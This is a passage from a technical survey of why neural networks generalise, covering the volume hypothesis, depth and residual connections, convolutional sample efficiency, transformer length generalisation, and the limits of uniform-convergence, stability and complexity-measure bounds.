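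Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region around the trained weights where the network's predictions stay nearly the same. They measured how far they could move the weights in random directions before the predictions changed by more than a set amount. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually flat directions account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. They therefore sampled flat directions more often and corrected for this in the average.

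For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a network drawn from the starting distribution would make nearly the same predictions was 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits for each of its 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits normally used to store one. The method usually underestimates volume, so the true probability may be far higher. Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted had smaller volumes than those that generalised well, and that the volume shrank as language models trained, as expected if they were learning more complex functions. These are correlations, like those for flatness, and they don't show that SGD found the networks because of their volume.

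### Whether SGD samples by volume

Volume can explain why ordinary training generalises only if SGD reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues presented evidence in 2021 that it nearly does, and described SGD as almost a Bayesian sampler. Peleg and Hein object that the approximations Mingard and colleagues used require infinitely wide networks.

Scherlis and Belrose, who favour the volume hypothesis, think that SGD probably doesn't exactly match Bayesian sampling in real networks. One reason is that adding the right kind of noise to every step would in principle turn SGD into a Bayesian sampler, but only after an unrealistically long run. A Bayesian sampler's results also eventually stop depending on its starting weights, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks stayed near their bad starting weights and generalised badly.

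SGD's distribution also differs from the Bayesian one within a single basin. In a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the Bayesian distribution has variance $1/(n\kappa)$, so it is narrower where the curvature is higher. In the diffusion approximation, SGD's variance is $\eta c/(2\kappa)$, where $c$ is the noise variance in that direction, so the two distributions can agree in every direction only if $c$ is the same in all of them. But the noise is stronger in directions of high curvature, and if $c$ is proportional to $\kappa$, SGD has the same variance in every direction.

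Scherlis and Belrose therefore defend a weaker claim, that SGD's probability of ending in a given basin is proportional to the basin's volume, however it moves within the basin. Random starting weights could make this roughly true, since a larger region is more likely to contain or lie near the starting point. This is compatible with the bad minima Liu and colleagues found, because the runs that reached them did not start from ordinary random weights.

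This view is harder to reconcile with the experiments on 16 images. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies the training images correctly, including many with a high loss, whereas SGD continues until the loss is low. That difference could explain why SGD's networks were more accurate. But Peleg and Hein found that after a single epoch, when SGD's normalised losses were similar to those of guess and check, its networks were still more accurate on average than randomly chosen networks with the same loss.

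## What the architecture contributes

A network's architecture, the pattern of its layers, affects which functions it can represent with a given number of units, whether gradient descent can train it, and which functions it tends to learn among those that fit the data. Theorems show that each effect can be very large on particular tasks, but well-tuned networks with quite different architectures often perform about equally well on ordinary images.

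### What depth makes possible

A deep network can represent some functions with far fewer units than a shallow one. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this using a triangle function made from two ReLU units:

$$h(z)=2\max(0,z)-4\max(0,\,z-\tfrac12).$$

As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, $h$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying $h$ to its own output gives two triangles, because $h(z)$ goes through every value from 0 to 1 once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further application doubles the number of triangles. A network with 20 layers and 40 hidden units can apply $h$ 20 times, which produces a zigzag with 1,048,576 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need over a million units to do the same, since each ReLU adds at most one kink.

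Telgarsky's theorem also covers approximations and shallow networks with more than one layer. Adding units to a layer adds kinks, whereas adding layers can multiply the number of kinks. A function with too few kinks stays on one side of one half over long stretches where the zigzag crosses that value many times, so it is far from the zigzag on about half of the intervals between crossings. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can match to within an average error of 1/64. For $k=20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units can't match it to within that error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network needs only about $k^2$ layers.

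The zigzag is an unusual target, because moving the input by one part in a million can take the output from 0 to 1. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard training cannot learn the sign of such a function, even in networks deep enough to represent it. The difficulty resembles that of learning parity, where the gradient contains almost no information about the target. Telgarsky's theorem therefore proves that a deep network can represent some functions with fewer units than a shallow one, but it doesn't prove that SGD can find that deep network.

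### Keeping signals alive through many layers

Depth also creates a problem for training, because the signal and the gradient can shrink or grow at every layer. Suppose each layer has a large number $m$ of ReLU units, and its starting weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v/m$. A ReLU removes half of the squared length of its input on average, so each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by $v/2$. The squared length of the gradient changes by the same factor at each layer on the way back. After 50 layers, the squared length has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{15}$ if $v=1$ and grown by the same factor if $v=4$. It stays the same if $v=2$, which is now a standard choice for ReLU networks.

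This choice preserves lengths but not angles. If the angle between two signals is $\theta$, the cosine of the angle after the next layer is

$$\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The second term is positive unless $\theta=0$, so the signals become more alike with every layer. For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine is 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. The last layer of a deep network therefore starts with almost the same features for every input.

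A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x+g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. Its derivative is the identity plus the derivative of $g$, which gives the gradient a direct path back to the early layers. If we also divide $g(x)$ by $\sqrt{50}$ in each layer of a 50-layer network, the vector's squared length grows by a factor of only about 2.7 in total, and perpendicular inputs produce outputs with a cosine of about 0.25 between them.

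Without that division, the squared length would double at every layer. Normalisation can also prevent this, by rescaling signals to a standard size. Many transformers normalise the signal that enters each block but not the running total to which the block adds its output. Each block then adds about the same amount to the squared length, which after 50 blocks is about 51 times its starting value instead of $2^{50}$ times.

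The classic evidence that residual connections help comes from He and colleagues, who introduced them for image networks in 2015. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. The deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed its signal through the remaining layers unchanged, so the problem was in training rather than in what the network could represent. With residual connections, the deeper networks had lower training error than the shallower ones. The ordinary networks already used normalisation, and He and colleagues checked that their gradients had not vanished, so shrinking signals cannot be the whole reason residual connections help.

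### Convolution and the amount of data

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so it detects a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting some weights equal to each other and others to zero. Any advantage of convolution must therefore come from what training finds. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved that this advantage is very large on some tasks.

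Their main task has $2d$ normally distributed inputs, and the label depends on whether the first $d$ or the last $d$ have the larger sum of squares. To get below a certain fixed error, a fully connected network trained by SGD needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, whatever its width and depth. For a suitable two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed does not grow with $d$.

The proof relies on rotations of the input space, which mix the values of different pixels rather than just turning the picture. The inputs affect a fully connected network only through the weighted sums $w\cdot x$ in its first layer, which stay the same if we rotate every input and every $w$ in the same way. The gradient for $w$ is a weighted sum of inputs, so it rotates too, and normally distributed starting weights have no preferred direction. SGD must therefore do equally well on the original task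 and on every rotated version of it.

To succeed, the network has to learn from the labels which rotated version it was given. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, so the number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with $d^2$. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so the network needs on the order of $d^2$ labels. The convolutional network does not need this search because the right version is built into its design. It sums the squares within each half and only has to learn how to combine the two sums.

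This argument allows momentum and weight decay but not Adam, because Adam's separate step size for each weight depends on the choice of axes. For Adam, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap using a different task. Two pixels are lit in a ring of $d$ pixels, and the network has to tell whether they are next to each other or have one dark pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an expected error of 25%, which is 300 examples if $d=3{,}000$. With only nine examples, a convolutional network that fits them has a 99% probability of learning the rule perfectly.

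Li and colleagues also trained both kinds of network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs by whether the red channel had a larger norm than the green one. The convolutional networks consistently did better. But this task suited them because the label depends on the same calculation at every pixel, and the theorem gives no estimate of the gap for recognising frogs or lorries. For any image task, the symmetry means that if we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network would do just as well on average, but a convolutional network would lose the local patterns that its filters detect.

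### The functions that random networks compute

The architecture also determines which functions random weights tend to produce, and so how much of the volume each function occupies. Suppose a single unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for all 128 possible inputs whenever none of its weights is positive. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is 1 in 128. If every function from seven bits to one bit were equally likely, the chance of getting this function would be 1 in $2^{128}$.

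Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2019 that networks with several layers have a similar bias. Random weights produced functions with simple, compressible tables of outputs many orders of magnitude more often than complex functions. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias affects how well networks generalise after training. They used tanh networks, in which larger starting weights weaken the bias towards simple functions. When the target was simple, trained networks with the weaker bias generalised worse. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed the bias while keeping the architecture and data the same.

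The size of the weights matters much less with ReLU, where, without added constants, it only rescales the output. Suppose two inputs have a cosine of 0.9. After one wide random ReLU layer their features have a cosine of 0.91, whatever the size of the weights. If the units compute a sine instead, the cosine is

$$\frac{\sinh(0.9\,s)}{\sinh(s)},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the weighted sums. For $s=1$ this is 0.87, but for $s=25$ it is only 0.08. A sine network with large weights therefore treats two similar inputs as almost unrelated, and its output changes erratically from one input to the next.

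Teney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from experiments with untrained networks. They found that a preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU, residual connections and normalisation, and that other choices can produce a preference for more complex functions. So "neural networks prefer simple functions" is an incomplete explanation of generalisation. The preference also helps only when the target function is simple in the same sense. For example, parity on many bits can be described in one line, but random networks rarely compute it.

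### Which rules transformers extend to longer inputs

Transformers can fit a rule perfectly on short inputs and then fail on longer ones, and theorists have recently become quite good at predicting when. The key component is attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. Averages work well for comparing counts, such as whether a string contains more a's than b's, but less well for tracking a state that can change at every step.

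Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, described this using a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". For example, it can check whether brackets balance by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. No C-RASP program can determine whether the number of a's in its input is even.

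Their theorem is about an idealised learner that is given the correct output for every input up to half the maximum length. Among the transformers that fit these outputs, the learner chooses one with close to the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the size of the weights and attention to particular distant positions. If a C-RASP program can compute the task and the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to that length.

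This guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. In any task it does cover, the outputs in the second half of an input of length $2N$ can depend on the first half only through a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. That is enough to convey a few counts, but copying a string of length $N$ takes about $N$ bits.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and then tested them on strings of up to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 languages with C-RASP programs but not on the other four.

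Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. The answer can depend on small details. For example, the language of strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order has a program, but the language of strings made of ab and aabb does not.

To see why, let $c$ be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, whenever a b takes $c$ down to $-1$, the next symbol must take it to $-2$, and this must happen only once before $c$ returns to 0. A program can check this by counting how often a b brings $c$ to $-1$ and to $-2$ and comparing the two counts. In the second language, $c$ may rise to 2 at most once before it returns to 0, but it doesn't have to. The string abaababb breaks this rule because, after the first ab,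 $c$ rises to 2 twice before returning to 0. Yet $c$ reaches each value as often as it does in the valid string aabbaabb. A program therefore can't use these counts to detect the error, and the algebraic proof shows that no other program can recognise the second language either.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols for training and up to 500 for testing. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after 50 symbols on the others. For the main results, they chose the settings that did best on the longest strings for each language, then reported the best run that fitted the training lengths perfectly. This selection favours success, which makes the failures convincing, but a typical training run might do worse on the languages with a program.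 Unlike most language models, the networks had no information about position apart from the order in which attention processes symbols.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that even when a rule will eventually extend to longer inputs, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for the training examples from the size of the program. This holds even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. The proof turns any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient training length could therefore be used to decide which equations have solutions, which mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do. If every calculation in the transformer has a fixed, finite precision, there is a limit on the training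 length needed, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

In that fixed-precision setting, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a bound that includes both the number of training strings, $N$, and their maximum length, $K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on longer strings is at most

$$\frac{\rho B_\delta}{N\,a_C(K)} .$$

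Here $B_\delta$ depends mainly on the size of the networks, and $\rho$ is at most 2. If two transformers disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most $C$. The factor $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts, where each succeeds with probability one over the alphabet size.

Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and $C=10$. With strings of length 10, $a_C$ is 1/1,024, but with length 20 it is 0.59. Doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. In experiments with ordinary training, Henry and colleagues also found that a fixed number of tokens could be much better used for longer strings than for more strings. The bound does not yet give realistic numbers for actual models, because its constants are enormous at normal precision.

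### Why different architectures often perform alike

Evidence from large image models, however, suggests that the choice of architecture matters less. According to Simon and colleagues, convolutional networks and vision transformers perform similarly when they have the same computing power, data and training methods. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the random-label experiments) reported in 2024 that diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, generate nearly identical images from the same noise whether they are built on convolutions or transformers. These models seem to have learned almost the same function, which is a closer match than equal accuracy, since two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes.

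Simon and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Theorists can predict the behaviour of diffusion models quite accurately by assuming that the models are biased towards local patterns and adapt to geometric structures in the images. If different architectures share these biases, they could learn similar functions from the same data.

These results do not contradict the theorem about convolution, because a vision transformer is very different from a fully connected network. It divides the image into patches and applies the same weights to each, much as a convolutional network shares weights across positions. The theorem is also about how many examples training needs. A network with a weaker built-in preference can catch up when there is enough data, and large models are usually trained on a lot of it.

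More data and larger models do not remove every difference between architectures, however. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Huang and colleagues note that LSTMs, an older design that updates an internal state after each symbol, do well on all 17 regular languages in their tests, including those on which transformers fail. A test limited to the training lengths might show no difference between LSTMs and transformers. The evidence that architectures perform alike comes mostly from inputs similar to the training data, so we can infer little from it about other inputs.

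Theory can predict which architecture will do better when there is an exact description of the task. For convolution, Li and colleagues knew both the distribution of the inputs and the rule for the labels. For regular languages, the rule is a finite-state machine that an algorithm can analyse. Nobody has such a description of photographs or ordinary text, so nobody can calculate how well an architecture's inductive bias matches them. The better architecture can also depend on how much data and computing power are available. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can reliably predict from the data and the architecture how quickly a network's loss will fall as data and computing power increase. Researchers therefore still have to train two good architectures to find out which is better.

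## Bounds from the size of the model class, and the limits proved for them

The oldest way to prove a generalisation bound is to show that the generalisation gap is small for every function the network could compute, including the one that training selects. For large networks, this approach nearly always gives vacuous bounds. Theorists have tried to tighten these bounds with better measures of complexity, but there are now proofs that some broad kinds of bound cannot be tight for every algorithm and every distribution.

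### From one function to a whole class

Take a single classifier $h$ that we choose before looking at the training data. Each of the $n$ training examples is then an independent test of $h$, like a toss of a biased coin. Write $\mathrm{err}(h)$ for its population error and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ for its training error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they are likely to be:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)>t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

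With 50,000 examples, the gap is below 0.7 percentage points with probability 99%.

This doesn't apply to a trained network, because training chooses the function after looking at the data. A classifier that guesses between two classes gets ten examples right about once in 1,000 attempts. If we try 5,000 such classifiers and keep the best, we will almost certainly find one that gets all ten right, but it will still be wrong on half of new examples.

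To allow for the choice, we can require the inequality to hold for every function in a class $\mathcal H$ at once. The probability that it fails for at least one function is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|\mathcal H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

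A guarantee that covers all the functions in a class simultaneously is an example of uniform convergence.

If each weight takes 32 bits, a network with $N$ weights can compute at most $2^{32N}$ functions. For Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, which has about 1.6 million weights, $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is about 37 million. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is about 19, although the gap cannot exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would require about 1.8 billion images or a network with only 45 weights.

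### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Two functions that agree on all the relevant examples don't need separate terms in the sum, so a bound can count the ways a class can label those examples instead of counting its functions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is based on this idea. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a threshold classifier labels every point on a line positive if it lies to the right of some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can make the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

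A class with VC dimension $d$ can label $n\ge d$ points in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways. Up to constants, the bound on the gap becomes $\sqrt{d\ln(en/d)/n}$, which is small if $d$ is much smaller than $n$. But a network that can fit any labels on $n$ points has a VC dimension of at least $n$, and Zhang and colleagues' construction does this with only slightly more than two weights per example. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a VC bound that grows like the width times the depth, divided by $\sqrt n$. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 21, ignoring constants.

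Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual distribution of inputs. It replaces the labels with random signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$ and measures how well the best function in the class can match them:

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$, the generalisation gap is at most $\mathfrak R+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\mathfrak R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class. $\mathfrak R$ is 0 for a class with only one function and 1 for a class that can fit any labels, so training a network on random labels nearly measures it directly. The networks fitted nearly all of their random labels, so $\mathfrak R$ is close to 1 for the class of all functions they can compute, and bounds based on it are vacuous.

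### Norm bounds, and how they change with more data

SGD might reach only a small part of the class when the labels are true. Norm-based bounds try to exploit this by considering only functions with small weights. For linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le W$ and inputs of length at most $B$,

$$\mathfrak R=\frac Wn\,\mathbb E\left\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\right\|\le\frac{WB}{\sqrt n},$$

because adding inputs with random signs makes them largely cancel. If $y\,w\cdot x$ is at least $\gamma$ on every training example, the gap is at most about $2WB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. With $W=10$, $B=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples this is 0.09, however many weights there are.

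For deep networks, the weight norms of different layers multiply. One of the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter examined has the form

$$\frac{B\,D\sqrt m}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;s_1s_2\cdots s_D\;\sqrt{\left(\frac{r_1}{s_1}\right)^2+\dots+\left(\frac{r_D}{s_D}\right)^2},$$

for $D$ layers of width $m$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $s_k$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$'s weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and $r_k$ is the distance between the layer's final and starting weights. If each of 20 layers can double the length of a vector, the product alone is over a million.

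Nagarajan and Kolter found a more serious problem with these bounds than their size. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST images until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With $n$ images, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. The bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, despite the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, whereas the cruder VC bound falls as $n$ grows. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bounds almost five times larger. These runs used one example per batch, and the problem was less severe with larger batches. Even so, a bound that gets worse with more data can't explain why more data helps.

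### Stability as an alternative to counting functions

Stability bounds compare the results of training on two datasets that differ in one example, and do not involve a class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\epsilon$ if this difference changes its expected loss on every input by at most $\epsilon$. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\epsilon$, because a training example and a new example come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes only which one the algorithm trained on.

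Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016) that SGD is stable if training is short enough. Suppose the loss on each example is convex and smooth, its slope is at most $G$, and each batch has one example. Two runs on datasets that differ in one example use the same example at most steps. A sufficiently small gradient step on a convex loss never moves two sets of weights further apart. Only when SGD draws the example that differs, which has probability $1/n$, can the distance grow, and then by at most $2\eta G$. After $T$ steps, the expected difference in loss is therefore at most

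$$\epsilon=\frac{2\eta G^2T}{n}.$$

With $G=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, ten epochs give $\epsilon=0.2$, whatever the number of weights.

Networks have non-convex losses, so a step can push the two runs apart even when they use the same example. If the curvature is at most $\beta$, each step can multiply the distance between them by up to $1+\eta\beta$. With $\eta\beta=0.01$, this allows a factor of $10^{43}$ over 10,000 steps, and at the edge of stability $\eta\beta$ is about 2. Hardt and colleagues avoided such growth by assuming that the step size shrinks like $1/t$, much faster than in ordinary training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the required limits on slope are not available for non-convex losses.

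Uniform stability also has to hold for every training set, including those with random labels. On random labels, Zhang and colleagues' procedure had a gap of about 0.9, so its stability constant for classification error must be at least that large. The same constant applies to true labels, so the resulting bound is uninformative there too. A sharper theorem about uniform stability would not solve this, because Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for losses between 0 and 1, the best known high-probability bound, of order $\epsilon+1/\sqrt n$, is already optimal up to logarithmic factors. Any stability argument that works for image networks must use a form of stability that depends on the data.

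### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by comparing more than 40 complexity measures. In their main experiment, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three choices per setting. The settings included width, depth, batch size and step size. They stopped training each network at about the same loss so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison.

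The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The last column averages over comparisons in which only one setting changes, which is a stricter test. A measure that depended only on depth would score 0.36 on the whole collection but 0.11 on this average.

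| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The sharpness measure depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before training error reaches 10%. The last row shows what a good predictor would achieve, with noise of two percentage points.

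The spectral-norm bound did worst, ordering only about 23% of pairs correctly. VC dimension also predicted the wrong order, because deeper and wider networks have a higher VC dimension but tended to generalise better. The best sharpness measure ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, but Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that sharpness predicts generalisation poorly for more modern networks.

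These averages can hide large failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at each measure's worst performance across different families of experiments. In the worst case, no measure was better than a coin flip at predicting whether a change would increase or decrease the gap. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well, but all had difficulty predicting the effects of width and depth.

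Even the path norm, one of the better measures in the table, depends heavily on the choice of optimiser and step size, even when these barely affect accuracy. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with different numbers of images. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same step size, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they cut Adam's step size to a tenth, the path norm was again high for small training sets, between 100,000 and a million, and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases.

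### A case where uniform convergence fails

One might hope to fix these bounds by finding a smaller class that contains only the functions SGD actually learns. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which even this fails. In the simplest, each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part $z$ is normally distributed with variance $32/D$ in each coordinate. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one step of size 1 to increase $y\,w\cdot x$ on each example. Its final weights are

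$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i .$$

On any example, the signal contributes 4 to $y\,w\cdot x$, and the classifier is correct when the total is positive. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about one in 25,000 new examples. On a training example, the learned noise weights include that example's own noise, which contributes about 32, so the total is about 36.

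If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the labels, the noise contributes $-32$, so the total is about $-28$ and the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, this reversed set is exactly as likely as the original to be drawn as a training set.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, but these must be the same sets for every function. If the bound holds on a random training set with probability three-quarters, then with probability at least one half it holds on both that set and its reversed version. The classifier that SGD learns from such a set has almost zero population error but misclassifies every example in the reversed set, so any uniform bound on the difference between population and training error must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only functions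 that SGD learns from training sets where the bound holds, all of which generalise almost perfectly.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 ReLU units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. After training, they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on randomly drawn test points fell steadily as the training set grew. They conjecture that overparameterised networks trained with SGD learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small irregularities around the training points.

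### How far the failure extends

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform bounds over a fixed set of functions are vacuous for particular constructed problems. They note that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates their result by describing it as a proof that every such bound must be vacuous in deep learning.

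The failure also depends on the bound being two-sided, meaning that it limits how far training error can be above or below population error. On the reversed set, the classifier's error is higher than its population error, but a guarantee only has to rule out population error being much higher than training error. A one-sided bound over the same class would be almost zero, since every function in the class has almost zero population error. But we would have to know this already to choose the class, so the bound would not explain why these functions generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation and reply that existing techniques bound both sides. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

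The result also does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability in this sense is different from the success of one algorithm on one distribution.

In defence of uniform convergence, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying it to a simpler predictor $q$ that behaves much like the learned predictor $h$. The gap for $h$ splits into three parts:

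$$\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)=\big[\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}(q)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}(q)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(q)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(q)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. Negrea and colleagues applied this to the linear regression model in which Bartlett and colleagues studied benign overfitting, using squared error. They proved that uniform convergence fails for the smallest solution that fits the noisy labels. It works for the smallest solution that would fit the same data without label noise, and they used this to bound the error of the solution that fits the noisy labels.

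In the signal-and-noise example, the obvious choice for $q$ is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Uniform convergence works well for $q$ because it has few weights. We still have to show that the noise weights seldom affect how new examples are classified, which the calculation above did using the known distribution of the noise. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows how to separate the weights in this way.

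### No free lunch

All these bounds limit the gap between training and population error. They are useful only if the class also contains a function with low training error, and theory alone can't tell us which class does. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we observe that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and have to predict $f(0)$. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, exactly $19^{15}$ give each possible value of $f(0)$.

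Most people would guess $f(x)=x$, so that $f(0)=0$. But $f(x)=x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the data, and gives $f(0)=9$. The first function belongs to the class $a_1x+a_0$, and the second to the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so counting functions gives both the same bound on the generalisation gap, and no reason to prefer the first guess.

This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible functions, every algorithm does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Any guarantee of low population error, as opposed to a small gap between training and population error, therefore needs some assumption about the data. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove this need, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is a learning problem of the same kind. Learning can still work on data such as photographs,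 because the function that labels them doesn't look like random noise, as most of the functions in the average do.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue for an assumption that favours functions computed by short programs. The ideal version, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so they measure length relative to the information the learner already has, which the programs can use.

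### Why no bound is tight for every algorithm

No-free-lunch theorems are about learning, but a similar argument applies to checking whether learning has succeeded. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, considered any estimate $E(h,S)$ of population error that depends only on the training set $S$ and the learned function $h$. They call a class estimable with accuracy $\epsilon$ if some such $E$ satisfies

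$$\big|E(h,S)-\mathrm{err}(h)\big|<\epsilon$$

with high probability for every algorithm and every distribution whose labels some function in the class predicts perfectly. If a class is not estimable, it has no bound that is always close to the true population error.

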